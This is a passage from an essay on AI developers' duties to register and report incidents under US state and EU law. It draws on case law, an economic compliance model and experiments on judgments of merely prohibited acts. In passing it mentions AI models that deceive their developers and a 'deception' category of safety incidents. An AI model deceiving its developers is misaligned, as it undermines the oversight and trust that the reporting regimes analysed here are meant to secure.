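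This argument is stronger against the part of the wrong that consists in disobedience. Duff asks that a rule be well designed to serve the common good, and a definition that leaves out the theft of weights can be criticised for failing to do so. Lee accepts that the culpability of disobeying can approach zero when a law does not serve the common good. Duff mentions, but does not develop, the idea that citizens may owe some obedience even to a "dumb" rule out of respect for the democratic process that produced it. So the late developer could fairly say that the gaps in the definition make its delay a little less blameworthy, but the concealing developer could not use this defence, because its wrong did not depend on how well the definition was drafted.

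Because of the gaps, a company can also comply fully and still behave badly. A developer that discovers the theft of its weights, foresees an attack on particular people and keeps quiet has not yet missed a required incident report. Morally, it is much like the concealing developer.

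## Strict liability in the courts and in economic models of compliance

If an AI company sends an incident report late because an employee miscounted the days, it has not disobeyed anybody in Youngjae Lee's sense, so the state needs another justification for fining it. American courts have offered several since 1849, when a Connecticut court held that a tavernkeeper could be guilty of selling liquor to a habitual drunkard even without knowing about the buyer's habit. Most of these justifications concern public danger and the difficulty of proving what somebody knew. A simple economic model suggests that liability without fault makes very little difference to whether companies file incident reports.

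### How American courts justified liability without fault

The leading early case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Balint et al* (1922). A 1914 statute allowed people to sell opium and coca products only in return for a written order on an official form, which the seller had to keep for two years for inspection. Prosecutors charged Balint and others with selling drugs without the form. A district judge dismissed the indictment because it did not allege that the sellers knew what the drugs were.

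The Supreme Court disagreed with the judge. Chief Justice William Howard Taft wrote that Congress had used a criminal penalty "to secure recorded evidence" of where the drugs went, so that officials could tax and restrain the trade. Prosecutors will struggle to prove that a seller knew what a drug was, even though the seller can find out. Taft thought Congress had decided that the danger to innocent buyers was worse than the injustice of punishing an innocent seller. He contrasted such regulatory measures with laws against mala in se, where the emphasis is on punishing the crime.

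This reasoning applies fairly easily to AI reporting. The developer is in the seller's position because it can read its own logs, which a regulator usually can't do.

Thirty years later, in *Morissette v. United States* (1952), the U.S. Supreme Court explained the limits of this reasoning. Morissette, a scrap collector, was on a deer hunting trip to an Air Force bombing range in Michigan when he took three tons of rusting practice-bomb casings in broad daylight. He made $84 from them. He said he thought the Air Force had abandoned the casings, but the trial judge refused to let the jury consider this, and the jury convicted him of taking government property. An appeals court upheld the conviction, relying on *Balint*.

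Justice Robert Jackson, writing for the Court, reversed the conviction. Theft had always required a guilty mind, and when Congress puts an old crime like this into a statute without mentioning intent, courts should assume that the crime still requires it. If Congress creates an offence with no such history and doesn't mention intent, courts may infer that none is required. Jackson also found one of Taft's arguments circular. Taft had said that courts could drop the requirement of knowledge where it would obstruct the statute's purpose, but requiring intent obstructs any statute if you assume that its purpose was to convict people without proof of intent.

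Jackson explained more fully than Taft why regulatory offences are different. Factories, fast traffic and the mass distribution of food and drugs had made ordinary neglect dangerous to large numbers of people. Many of the new offences consisted of failing to do something, and many injured nobody directly but weakened a system of controls, to the same extent whatever the offender intended. The accused could usually have prevented the breach with reasonable care. Penalties were commonly small, and a conviction did little damage to the offender's reputation. Jackson thought that these features, and not the label malum prohibitum alone, justified dispensing with intent.

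Most of these features fit the AI duties. If an incident report is missing, the regulator is equally uninformed whether the company hid the incident or forgot the form. California's law doesn't mention fault, and because the duties are new, a court is more likely to conclude that none is required than it would be for theft. The penalties are also civil, which weakens objections based on criminal law. The size of the penalty is more debatable. A million dollars is a large sum, but for a company just above the $500 million revenue threshold it is 0.2% of a year's revenue, comparable to a $100 fine for somebody who earns $50,000.

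In *United States v. Park* (1975), the U.S. Supreme Court applied similar reasoning to a chief executive. John Park ran Acme Markets, a food chain with 874 shops and about 36,000 employees. In 1970 the Food and Drug Administration wrote to him about rodents in the company's Philadelphia warehouse, and the next year inspectors found rodents in Baltimore too. Acme pleaded guilty, but Park went to trial and testified that he had left sanitation to dependable subordinates. The jury convicted him, and the trial court fined him $50 on each of five counts.

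Six of the nine justices upheld the conviction. They held that people in Park's position must seek out and remedy violations and, above all, take measures to prevent them. A manager can defend himself by offering evidence that he was powerless to prevent or correct the violation. Justice Potter Stewart, who dissented over the jury instructions, agreed with the standard but described it as "the language of negligence". So even in a leading case on liability without awareness of wrongdoing, the judges were partly asking whether Park had done what his position required.

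In an earlier case under the same food and drug law, the Court noted that Congress wanted to stop companies from treating the penalties as a licence fee for an illegitimate business. Penalties totalling $250 probably did little to stop Acme from doing so.

### Canada's due diligence defence

In *R. v. Sault Ste. Marie (City)* (1978), the Supreme Court of Canada formally recognised a role for negligence in strict liability. The city had hired a company to dispose of its rubbish, and the company piled it on freshwater springs, to within twenty feet of a creek, and polluted the water. Ontario prosecuted the city as well as the company, and the lower courts disagreed on what the prosecution had to prove about the city's state of mind.

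Justice Brian Dickson, writing for the Court, divided offences into three categories:

- for true crimes, the prosecution must prove intent, knowledge or recklessness;
- for *strict liability* offences, the prosecution need only prove the prohibited act, but the accused can escape by proving that it took all reasonable care;
- for *absolute liability* offences, the act is enough and care is no defence.

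Regulatory offences fall into the middle category, strict liability, unless the legislature has made it clear that guilt follows from the act alone. Strict liability differs from absolute liability only in allowing a due diligence defence, which the accused must prove on the balance of probabilities. American lawyers often use "strict liability" for what Dickson called absolute liability.

Dickson considered two main arguments for absolute liability: that people take more care if they know no excuse will work, and that the courts could not cope if prosecutors had to prove fault in every petty case. He answered that there was "no evidence" for the first. Somebody who already takes every reasonable precaution has little reason to take another if no amount of care is a defence. The injustice of a conviction may also breed cynicism about the law. He answered the second argument by noting that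 courts already hear evidence of care when they decide on a sentence, so they may as well hear it when they decide on guilt. Dickson added that fines for such offences had once been $20 or $25 but could now run to thousands of dollars, with prison for a second conviction.

The accused still bears the burden of proof. Roach's *Regulatory Offences and Corporate Crime* explains that Canadian courts accept this as a justified limit on the presumption of innocence, because people who choose to enter a regulated field can expect to have to show that they were careful, and because outsiders find it difficult to prove fault inside a large organisation. Roach's examples of regulatory offences include carrying on a regulated activity without a licence, where the state convicts because the breach frustrates the regulatory scheme rather than because it deserves denunciation.

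For a company, due diligence means having a proper system to prevent the offence and taking reasonable steps to make it work. Under such a rule, the AI company whose employee miscounted the days might escape a fine if it had automatic reminders and a second person checking the dates, but would probably be fined if it relied on one engineer to remember the deadline. The Canadian rule lies between California's text, which offers no such defence, and the EU's fault requirement for model providers.

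### Registration without notice, and the gambler's cheques

In two American cases about duties to give the state information, the courts were more sympathetic to people who did not know they were breaking the law. In *Lambert v. California* (1957), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a Los Angeles ordinance that required anyone with a felony conviction to register with the police if they stayed in the city for more than five days. Lambert had a forgery conviction and had lived in the city for over seven years. Police arrested her on suspicion of another offence, and prosecutors then charged her with failing to register. The trial court refused to hear evidence that she did not know about the ordinance, fined her $250 and put her on probation for three years.

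The Supreme Court reversed the conviction by a narrow majority. Justice William Douglas called her conduct "wholly passive", since she had only lived in the city, which would not lead a person to ask whether she had to register. The Constitution therefore required proof that she knew of the duty, or at least that she probably knew. Justice Felix Frankfurter thought the distinction between acting and failing to act was untenable and would endanger innumerable registration laws. He predicted that the case would become "a derelict on the waters of the law". *Lambert Revisited* argues against reading the case as a general constitutional principle that criminal laws must alert the average citizen's conscience.

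*Lambert* is unlikely to help an AI developer. Douglas distinguished the ordinance from registration laws that resemble business licensing, and New York's requirement to file a disclosure statement is one of those laws. Training a frontier model is also far from passive conduct. A company that becomes a "large" developer only because a richer company has bought it might overlook its new status, but the acquisition ought to prompt its lawyers to check.

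In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Ratzlaf et ux. v. United States* (1994), the defendant knew about the reporting duty. Waldemar Ratzlaf owed a Reno casino $160,000 from blackjack. He brought $100,000 in cash, and the casino told him that it had to report cash transactions above $10,000. It then lent him a limousine and an employee to take him round the local banks. Since banks have to make the same reports, he bought a cashier's cheque for less than $10,000 at each one. Federal law forbids splitting up transactions to evade the reports, which is called structuring, and a jury convicted him of it.

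The penalty applied only to a person "willfully violating" the law, so five justices held that the government had to prove that Ratzlaf knew structuring was illegal. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg rejected the government's argument that nobody structures innocently, writing that the practice was "not inevitably nefarious". A shopkeeper might deposit $9,500 twice a week to lower the risk of a tax audit, and somebody else might make small deposits for fear that a bank's report would attract burglars.

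Structuring is not obviously wrong, so a person could plausibly do it without realising that it was a crime, and the majority thought it unfair to assume otherwise. This also made it hard to prove that defendants knew the law. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *2033. Structuring*, prosecutors had to drop many pending cases because investigators had generally not collected evidence of that knowledge. Many people who had already been convicted petitioned the courts. Congress removed the "willfully" requirement for structuring in September of the same year, so prosecutors now only have to prove that the defendant intended to evade the report. Williams, in *The Willful Standard in Bank Criminal Statutes*, argues that the higher standard may still apply to other regulatory offences that use the word.

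The American AI laws do not use the word "willfully" for missing reports, so *Ratzlaf* would probably not protect a developer that claimed not to know its duty. The episode shows how much a fault requirement can hinder a regulator when the breach does not look wrong. Removing the requirement helped prosecutors with cases they had already found but did not help them find new ones.

### A model of the decision to report

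Economists since Gary Becker in the 1960s have modelled offenders as people who compare the gain from an offence with the chance and size of the punishment. A simple version for reporting duties is that a firm files if

*c* + *h* ≤ *d*(*qF* + *R*) + *m*

where

- *c* is the cost of preparing and filing the document;
- *h* is the harm that disclosure does to the firm, such as lost customers, lawsuits or unwelcome attention from regulators;
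- *d* is the detection rate, meaning the chance that somebody discovers a failure to file;
- *q* is the chance of a penalty once somebody has discovered the failure;
- *F* is the fine;
- *R* is the reputational loss if the failure comes to light;
- *m* is the moral motive in money terms, or what the firm would give up to do what it thinks it should.

The left side is the cost of filing, and the right side is the firm's expected loss from staying silent plus the value it places on doing the right thing. *R* is outside the product *qF* because newspapers may report a concealed incident even if no penalty follows. The model assumes the firm cares only about average outcomes and knows it has something to file.

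Strict liability raises *q* because the state no longer has to prove fault. It leaves *d* unchanged because it does not make a missing report easier to notice.

An invented example shows how much this matters. For now, *R* and *m* are zero, so only the fine can make the firm file, and *F* is $1 million. Filing a registration or an incident report costs $50,000. Registration does the firm no further harm, and *d* is 0.9 because officials can easily check a published list against the companies that sell frontier models. An incident report does the firm a further $2 million of harm, and *d* is 0.1 because only insiders know about the incident. *q* is 0.5 where the state must prove fault and 1 under strict liability.

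| Duty and rule | Cost of filing (*c* + *h*) | *d* | *q* | Expected fine (*dqF*) | Does the firm file? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registration, fault required | $50,000 | 0.9 | 0.5 | $450,000 | Yes |
| Registration, strict liability | $50,000 | 0.9 | 1 | $900,000 | Yes |
| Incident report, fault required | $2,050,000 | 0.1 | 0.5 | $50,000 | No |
| Incident report, strict liability | $2,050,000 | 0.1 | 1 | $100,000 | No |
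| Incident report, strict liability and certain detection | $2,050,000 | 1 | 1 | $1,000,000 | No |

The firm registers without any moral motive, and it would still register if the detection rate fell to 0.1. It would also register if the fine were smaller, such as a full year of New York's daily penalties, $365,000, which gives an expected fine of about $164,000 where the state must prove fault. If registration has low moral salience, that may therefore not matter much.

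Strict liability could matter for registration if a developer's share of the scheme's running costs is large. Suppose the state recovers an unpaid share only when it also recovers the daily penalties. On the figures above, a firm facing one year's bill would register if its share was below about $208,000 when the state must prove fault, or below about $2.8 million under strict liability.

For incident reports, however, strict liability doubles the expected fine but the firm still saves almost $2 million by not reporting. Even certain detection would not make reporting worthwhile, because the fine is smaller than the harm from disclosure. New York's $3 million maximum for later violations would make it worthwhile under strict liability only if the detection rate reached about 68%.

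With *d* at 0.1 and *q* at 1, the reputational loss *R* would have to reach $19.5 million before the firm reported. If the state had to prove fault, *R* would have to reach $20 million, so strict liability reduces the required loss by only 2.5%. A loss of that size is quite possible for a company whose customers trust it with sensitive work. But the firm bears the loss only if somebody finds out, so at this detection rate each dollar of *R* adds ten cents to the expected cost of not reporting.

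The moral motive is not discounted in this way, because people inside the firm know what they did even if nobody else does. In the example, *m* would have to be worth $1.95 million under strict liability. That is a lot to expect from conscience alone, though the moral reason to comply is strongest for incident reports, since concealing a danger is wrong even without a statute. Estimating the size of the moral motive requires evidence from surveys and behavioural studies.

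A larger fine would also get the firm to report. With the same detection rate, $20.5 million would be enough if discovery always led to a fine, or $41 million if the chance of a penalty after discovery were only 0.5. The EU's maximum fine, 3% of turnover, reaches $41 million for a company with a turnover of about $1.4 billion. If the Commission were willing to impose the maximum, this firm would report under the EU's rule, even though that rule requires proof of fault, but would not report under California's.

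Jackson defended liability without fault partly because penalties were small, but if the model is right, small penalties are the main reason such liability would fail to produce incident reports. If a legislature raised the fine to $20 million, a judge might well want to know whether the company had been careless, and Dickson named the importance of the penalty as one factor in deciding whether liability is absolute. A legislature may therefore have to choose between a modest fine that it can impose without fault and a heavy one that comes with a defence.

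The $2 million of harm is the figure most open to dispute. California keeps incident reports confidential, which ought to lower *h* considerably. If *h* were zero, filing and silence would both cost $50,000, so the firm would just about report even where the state had to prove fault. Strict liability changes the decision only if *h* is above zero and no more than $50,000. For most values of *h*, then, confidentiality would do more for compliance than strict liability would. However, it also prevents customers and journalists from noticing that a report is missing.

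Strict liability would also not raise *q* to 1, because a company could still argue that the event was not a critical safety incident, particularly if it fell in the deception category.

### Paying companies not to look

The model assumes that the firm already knows about the incident. Arlen (1994), in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability*, pointed out that a firm liable for every breach that comes to light increases its own liability by searching for breaches, so it may do better not to search. Arlen and Kraakman (1997), in *Controlling Corporate Misconduct*, built a general comparison of liability rules around this problem.

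California's reporting deadline runs only from discovery, so a company that never reads its logs may never have to report. Suppose that, if it did read them, it would find one incident a year and, on the figures above, not report it. Reading the logs would then cost it an expected $50,000 a year in fines if the state must prove fault and $100,000 under strict liability, and it would report nothing in either case.

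Developers have other reasons to read their logs. A model that deceives its developer is a bad product, and most companies would prefer to discover the deception before the model does something worse. These benefits could easily exceed $100,000. The incentive not to look is probably strongest for borderline events, where the company expects to learn little of use.

Arlen and Kraakman distinguish two kinds of measures that a firm can take against misconduct by its employees. *Preventive measures*, such as financial controls, make misconduct harder or less profitable. *Policing measures*, such as monitoring, investigating and reporting, make the authorities more likely to punish misconduct. Strict liability encourages prevention quite well, because the firm is liable for any misconduct it fails to prevent. To encourage policing, Arlen and Kraakman favour rules that make a firm liable, or more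 heavily liable, when it fails in a specific duty to monitor or report.

They also argue that a firm's promise to report all misconduct may not be credible enough to deter its staff, who know that reporting will be expensive once misconduct has happened. Strict liability does not solve this problem, since it does not reward the firm for keeping its promise. An AI company that promises to report incidents is in a similar position, except that its promise is mostly meant for the public and its own safety staff.

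Their preferred solution combines high penalties with reductions for firms that monitor and report. Even a firm that fulfilled all its duties would owe the harm it caused divided by the probability of detection, and a firm that neglected them would owe more. For a breach that does $2 million of damage to others and has a one in ten chance of being detected, the firm that fulfilled its duties would owe $20 million. The American AI laws cap penalties at $1 million, so they cannot impose penalties of this size.

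They do contain part of the idea, because they penalise a large developer that does not follow its own safety framework. A company that promises to review its logs weekly and then stops has committed a breach even if the logs contain nothing of interest, so it cannot escape all liability by not checking them. How well this works depends on what the company has promised. A Canadian-style due diligence defence would also encourage companies to check, because a company could use it only if it had a working system to show the court.

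### Lower penalties for companies that come forward

Many enforcement schemes are more lenient towards offenders who report themselves. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, identified two advantages of this approach. The authorities save money because they do not have to detect people who have already come forward, and offenders bear less risk because they exchange an uncertain penalty for a certain one.

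Suppose an incident report would reveal that a developer had skipped a test promised in its framework, and that skipping the test carries its own $1 million penalty. Suppose also that this penalty is the only harm from disclosure and that strict liability applies. Reporting would cost the developer $50,000 plus a certain $1 million. If it doesn't report, it has a one in ten chance of paying $1 million for the skipped test and another $1 million for the missing report, an expected cost of $200,000, so it keeps quiet.

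If the state instead charges a self-reporting developer only $100,000 for the skipped test, reporting costs $150,000 in total. Silence still costs $200,000, so the developer reports. The average penalty for skipping a test stays the same, because catching one offender in ten and fining it $1 million also comes to $100,000 per offender. The state now collects the money without having to find offenders, and it learns about the incident.

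The gain from reducing risk is probably minor here, because a company with $500 million in revenue can tolerate a gamble with $1 million at stake. The saving on detection is more valuable, because a regulator of AI companies is weakest at detection. But leniency cannot do much about commercial harm. If the developer expects to lose $2 million of business when customers hear about the incident, cancelling the whole penalty would not persuade it to report.

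### Too many reports

A fine high enough to make firms report every serious incident also makes each report less informative, a side effect economists know from banking. Banks must report suspicious transactions and face fines if they fail to report money laundering. Takáts (2006), in *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”*, showed that if the fines are excessive, banks protect themselves by reporting transactions that are less suspicious. Investigators, who use the reports to choose their targets, then learn less from each one.

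The same thing happens in the reporting model when the firm is unsure whether an event counts as an incident. Suppose a minor event would cost $50,000 to report and do no other harm. Under strict liability, with a $1 million fine and a detection rate of 0.1, the firm reports the event only if it sees at least a 50% chance that the event counts. If the fine is $20.5 million, which was just enough to make the firm report the serious incident, it reports the minor event whenever that chance is above about 2.4%.

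Over-reporting is likely to be a less serious problem for AI than for banking, at least for now. Only a few companies are large frontier developers, and a regulator with competent staff could read a few hundred doubtful reports a year. It might even welcome them, since the statutory definition leaves out many near misses. But the extra reports would distort the annual public summaries, because readers could not tell whether a rise in reports reflected more danger or more caution by developers.

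Evidence from Italy suggests that pressure on banks does not always lower the quality of their reports. In *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting*, Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019) used confidential data from the Bank of Italy and the country's anti-money-laundering authority to study what banks filed before and after on-site inspections. Inspected banks then filed more reports, especially if the authorities followed up with an intervention, and the increase was not limited to low-quality reports. The study tested inspections rather than larger fines, so Takáts could still be right about fines. Inspections may have a different effect because an inspector can criticise a bank for useless reports as well as missing ones, whereas a fine for failing to report penalises only the missing ones.

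## Experiments on how people judge conduct that is merely prohibited

In the reporting model, a firm with a lot to lose from disclosure may need a strong moral motive to report an incident. That motive may be weak if people see little wrong with a missed filing. Psychologists have run many experiments on whether people blame an act less when only a statute makes it wrong, though with cases of speeding, theft and undeclared cash rather than AI filings. The results only partly support the idea that people do.

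### What the offender knew

Giffin and Lombrozo (2016), in *Wrong or Merely Prohibited*, asked whether lay people treat strict liability crimes differently from ordinary crimes, for which prosecutors must prove a guilty mind. In their first experiment, 396 American adults each read a story online about one of eight crimes and rated, from 1 to 7, how morally wrong the act was and how much punishment it deserved. Four of the crimes carry strict liability in most US states: speeding, statutory rape, incest and selling drugs to minors. Each was paired with a similar ordinary crime, such as reckless driving for speeding. Participants were not told which crimes carried strict liability.

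The stories differed in what the offender knew. In one version of the speeding story, Alan watches his speedometer climb to 70 in a 55 mph zone and doesn't slow down. In another, he checks it regularly, but it is broken. In a third, a mechanic has tampered with the speedometer after an argument over a bill. The last version leaves out what Alan knew.

Innocent ignorance excused offenders much less for strict liability crimes than for ordinary crimes. For ordinary crimes, it lowered the average punishment rating from 4.27 to 2.10, a very large effect (*d* = 1.40, where *d* is the difference divided by the typical spread of the ratings). For strict liability crimes, the rating fell only from 3.96 to 3.28 (*d* = 0.38), which was not statistically significant. People still gave some weight to what these offenders knew, since moral censure fell from 4.78 to 3.44.

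This experiment suggests that the public may object less to convicting careful people than the Canadian judge Brian Dickson feared. An AI company that miscounts the days before an incident report is due might get little sympathy.

In the same experiment, participants on average censured strict liability crimes slightly more than the matched ordinary crimes (3.87 against 3.44), which counts against the view that such crimes seem trivial. The difference came from stories in which the offender was ignorant or the text did not say whether the offender knew. When the offender knew, participants censured the ordinary crimes slightly more (5.14 against 4.78).

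Giffin and Lombrozo were cautious about interpreting the averages, because they depend on which crimes the researchers chose. In a supplementary experiment they compared speeding, drink-driving, statutory rape and selling drugs near a school with theft, burglary, battery and sexual battery. Participants rated knowing offenders 4.04 for the strict liability crimes and 6.02 for the ordinary ones. Strict liability is also a poor proxy for malum prohibitum, since few people think statutory rape or incest is wrong only because a statute prohibits it.

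### When the act becomes legal on a technicality

The second experiment tested more directly how far people's judgement that an act is wrong depends on the law. Another 413 people each judged one of 20 crimes. The researchers then told them that the law had changed on a technicality, so the act was no longer a crime, and asked them to judge it again. In one story Alan shoots a protected bird, and after his arrest an officer learns that the species is no longer on the protected list, although nothing about the bird's situation has changed.

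Censure fell by an average of 0.91 points for strict liability crimes and 0.50 for ordinary ones. The difference is real but modest (*d* = 0.31). If answers are roughly normally distributed, a randomly chosen participant judging a strict liability crime would show a larger fall than one judging an ordinary crime only about 59% of the time.

The table shows some of the individual crimes. The last column comes from the third experiment, in which people rated how arbitrary each rule seemed.

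| Crime | Type | Fall in censure (points) | Change in proposed fine | Arbitrariness of the rule (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding | Strict liability | 1.65 | −$273 | 3.03 |
| Shooting a protected bird | Strict liability | 1.45 | −$4,581 | 3.05 |
| Reckless driving | Ordinary | 1.30 | +$1,601 | 2.74 |
| Illegal dumping | Strict liability | 0.85 | −$10,094 | 2.63 |
| Possessing an unregistered firearm | Strict liability | 0.45 | −$6,421 | 2.87 |
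| Marrying a first cousin | Ordinary | 0.20 | −$2,326 | 3.70 |
| Theft | Ordinary | 0.20 | −$614 | 2.37 |
| Drug distribution | Ordinary | 0.15 | −$716 | 2.87 |

Most of the censure seems to have remained after legalisation. In the earlier experiments, participants gave censure ratings between 4 and 4.5 to strict liability stories that left out what the offender knew. If ratings started at a similar level here, a fall of 0.91 removed between a quarter and a third of the censure above the bottom of the scale. Participants may have partly blamed the offender for being willing to break the law, because the offender acted before anyone mentioned the change. That is unlikely to explain much of the remaining censure, since participants mostly assumed that strict liability offenders had not known the key fact.

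Of the 20 crimes, the unregistered firearm offence is the closest to breach of a registration duty, and its results do not fit the simple theory. Legalisation lowered censure by only 0.45 points, less than the average even for ordinary crimes, but it lowered the proposed fine by $6,421, more than the strict liability average of $4,844. People apparently thought the owner should pay less without thinking much better of the owner. Only about 20 people judged each crime, and they could propose fines of up to $100,000, so one or two extreme answers could have moved these figures. Such answers probably explain why the proposed fine for reckless driving rose after it became legal.

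Giffin and Lombrozo suggest that the firearm rule stands out because it has no arbitrary cut-off. A speed limit could be 50 or 60, but a gun is either registered or not. People may also have been reacting to the danger of guns, or suspecting that an owner who avoids the register has something to hide. All of these reasons could apply to an AI developer that never files New York's disclosure statement. If so, people might judge that developer more harshly than the philosophical arguments suggest, and might be more forgiving of an incident report that arrives on day seven instead of day three. A late tax form or an expired fishing licence would have been a better test of how people judge pure paperwork offences, but none of the 20 crimes consisted only of failing to file something.

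### Whether arbitrary rules explain the pattern

In the third experiment, 404 people judged an offender who had acted in ignorance, judged him again as if he had known, and then rated how arbitrary all 20 rules were. They rated strict liability rules as only slightly more arbitrary than the others (2.99 against 2.93, *d* = 0.04). The more arbitrary a person found a rule, the less the offender's knowledge affected that person's censure, but the correlation of −0.13 accounts for less than 2% of the variation.

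This experiment also weakened the original finding. Across all 20 crimes, knowledge affected censure about as much for strict liability crimes as for ordinary ones. The difference reappeared when the researchers excluded the six newer crimes, which include the unregistered firearm, and looked only at the 14 they had used before. For punishment, the difference barely held across all 20.

Giffin and Lombrozo (2018) tested arbitrariness more carefully in a follow-up, reported in *An Actor’s Knowledge and Intent Are More Important in Evaluating Moral Transgressions*. They invented a school for aliens so that participants would have no prior opinions about its rules. One rule forbids loud humming within 15 feet of an occupied classroom. Some of the 240 participants read that the school had picked 15 feet fairly arbitrarily, and others that the aliens' hearing cuts out at almost exactly that distance.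 Learning that a pupil had knowingly broken the rule raised the wrongness rating by 1.81 points on a seven-point scale when the distance was arbitrary and by 2.37 when it was not.

In another experiment, the pupils always believed that the limit was arbitrary, but half of the participants read that it secretly had a scientific basis. The difference in judgments then disappeared. Participants were apparently judging the rule-breaker by what the rule-breaker thought about the rule. If New York has a good reason for requiring incident reports within 72 hours, explaining it to developers might therefore make deliberate lateness look worse.

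But arbitrariness explained only part of the results. When the researchers removed the alien rules, wrongness ratings fell by similar amounts for arbitrary and non-arbitrary limits. Only the proposed punishment depended more on the rule when the limit was arbitrary.

### What the word "illegal" adds

If illegality itself makes an act seem wrong, a malum prohibitum offence may carry some moral weight from the day the statute takes effect. *Breaking the law makes people seem less moral* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2026) describes four experiments on whether illegality has this effect, which the psychologist ran with Jonathan Fugelsang and Alexander Walker. The 1,053 participants, recruited in Canada, read about acts in made-up countries, such as hunting deer, burning a flag or abandoning a shopping cart. The researchers described the same act as illegal to some and "not illegal" to others, or switched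 the label from story to story.

In every experiment, people judged the illegal act more wrong and the person who did it less moral. They did so even when the person had broken the law by accident, and even when a totalitarian government had made the law without giving citizens any say. *Between Law and Conscience*, an earlier version of the work, suggested that people use legality as a mental shortcut in moral judgements. The shortcut most influenced people who saw respect for authority as a virtue.

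In one experiment, some participants also learned whether local residents found the act acceptable. Illegality affected participants' judgments most when residents disapproved too, and had no significant effect when the law and local opinion conflicted. For an AI company's staff, the equivalent of local residents is probably other people in the industry. If most of them think incident reports are useless, the law may do little to make failing to report seem wrong. It may do more if they already expect companies to report.

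People could argue about the morality of all these acts before any law covered them. Lane, Nosenzo and Sonderegger (2021), in *Law and Norms*, isolated the law's effect by comparing acts on either side of a legal threshold. Driving with 0.079% alcohol in the blood is almost exactly as dangerous as driving with 0.081%, so if people disapprove much more of driving at the higher level, the 0.08% limit must be the reason. The experiments paid about 5,800 people in Britain and China to reveal what they thought others would find socially appropriate.

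One of the five behaviours was bringing cash into a country without declaring it, which breaches a reporting duty. Disapproval jumped sharply at the amount where the duty to declare began. It also jumped at the legal ages for sex and for buying alcohol, but little or not at all at the legal limits for speeding and drink-driving. Arbitrary lines unrelated to the law had no such effect. Lane and colleagues (2023) published a later version of the study with about 7,000 participants, including some in the United States, and again found that laws can change social norms.

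Lane and colleagues explain the jumps by what a breach reveals about a person. Someone who carries slightly too much cash past customs has risked a penalty to avoid a form, and observers conclude that this person is less honest. People did rate those who broke the law as less trustworthy, honest and altruistic. The results seem to vary with how deliberate each breach looks and how well the police can detect it. A driver can drift over a speed limit without noticing, whereas a company that never registers its frontier models has presumably decided not to. These results are probably the best experimental evidence that failing to report can look wrong even when the reporting threshold is a convention.

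How officials respond to a breach can also affect moral opinion. In the four studies in *Law and moral order*, participants judged ethically questionable conduct more permissible if the authorities had closed the case or exonerated the person than if they had indicted or convicted them. Closing a case without charges had about the same effect as exoneration. A state that quietly drops its first cases against AI developers might therefore lead the public to think that failing to report is acceptable, even if it dropped them only for lack of staff.

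### Not knowing the law

People seem readier to excuse offenders who know all the facts but have never heard of the law than offenders who, like Alan with his broken speedometer, are ignorant of a fact. *Morality Influences How People Apply the Ignorance of the Law Defense* (2007) contains four studies of ignorance of the law and is especially relevant because most of the offences are regulatory.

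In the third study, 75 Princeton students read about a visitor who entered the United States with a large sum of money, unaware that customs rules forbade it. The visitor was either buying medical equipment for sick children, buying cheap concrete as the manager of a foreign construction company, or buying heroin. The students were about as lenient toward the construction manager as toward the medical buyer, with average sentences of 0.92 and 0.88 on a scale that ran up to 7, compared with 2.56 for the heroin buyer. Even so, 52% of those who judged the manager or the medical buyer voted to convict, compared with 76% for the heroin buyer.

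The contrast was starker in the first study, which had only 17 students. There, 24% would convict a researcher who unknowingly broke a law by collecting dead coral to save a reef, but 94% would convict a drug boss who unknowingly broke a customs rule. Ignorance also mattered in the second study, where students convicted 46% of well-meaning offenders who did not know the law and 69% of those who did. Knowing disobedience counted against offenders even when their motives were good, which fits Youngjae Lee's view that disobedience adds to an offender's culpability.

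A fourth study, of 172 Princeton staff members, had similar results. The average sentence was 1.96 for offenders who did not know the law and 3.25 for those who did. Motive significantly affected conviction rates only when the offender did not know the law.

On this evidence, people would probably be lenient towards a well-behaved developer that had never heard of New York's disclosure statement, and show little leniency to one that was hiding a dangerous model. However, large AI developers employ lawyers, and several took part in public debates about these laws. The researchers wondered whether people would accept ignorance of building law from a major property developer as readily as from someone repairing their own house, but did not test this. Participants treated the construction manager leniently, but customs law was outside his line of work.

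### The letter and the spirit of a rule

A breach can also seem harmless because it does not defeat the purpose of the rule. *The letter versus the spirit of the law* (Garcia, Chen and Gordon, 2014) reports five small online studies of such breaches. In the first, 81 people imagined driving in a 55 mph zone. None of those who imagined driving at 57 mph thought they should get a ticket, although three quarters accepted that they were breaking the law. Of those who imagined driving at 87 mph, 88% thought they deserved a ticket.

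People were less forgiving about parking. When a car crossed the painted line towards a wall, where it could not block anyone, 52% still thought the driver should get a ticket, compared with 97% when it took up part of another space. In another study, participants judged three scenarios, including one in which someone left a $500 speaking fee off a tax return. The more strongly they felt that this defeated the purpose of the law, the more they thought it deserved a penalty.

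Garcia and colleagues conclude that the spirit of a law matters more to people than its letter, but their fourth study does not support this very well. Half of its 60 participants imagined that they were disabled and had parked a friend's car, which lacked the required number plate, in a disabled space. The other half imagined that they were not disabled but had parked a car with the right plate there. Only 37% thought the disabled driver had violated the law's purpose, but 57% favoured a ticket. For the driver with no disability, 80% saw a violation of the purpose and 33% favoured a ticket. Support for a ticket was therefore higher for the driver who broke the letter of the law, although the difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

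An AI company can violate the text of a law or its purpose without violating both. A company that tests its models thoroughly but never registers resembles the disabled driver, and about half of the public might want to penalise it. A company that keeps quiet about stolen model weights because the law does not yet require a report resembles the driver with the borrowed plate. People may well think that it has defeated the purpose of the law and still hesitate to fine it.

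### Judging a stranger and running a compliance department

In nearly all of these experiments, lay people judged an individual in a short story. Few of the stories involved a business, and no participants were asked how wrong it was for an organisation to miss a filing. A compliance officer, by contrast, decides on behalf of a company, usually with advice from lawyers and pressure from managers, and could lose their job.

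Legal training may matter less than one would expect. *Apply the Laws, if They are Good* (2024) surveyed 167 lay people and 141 people with some legal training about whether judges should apply immoral laws. The better people thought a law was, the more they wanted judges to apply it, and the relationship was surprisingly strong. If company lawyers think this way, their opinion of a reporting law could affect how generously they read its definitions. But the survey covered laws that people might find seriously immoral, and a duty to fill in a form is unlikely to provoke such resistance.

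Judging a breach is also different from obeying the rule. Someone may think a late report is trivial but still file on time because of a calendar reminder, or be appalled by concealment but keep quiet when a manager insists. The experiments therefore give only indirect evidence about the moral motive *m* in the reporting model.

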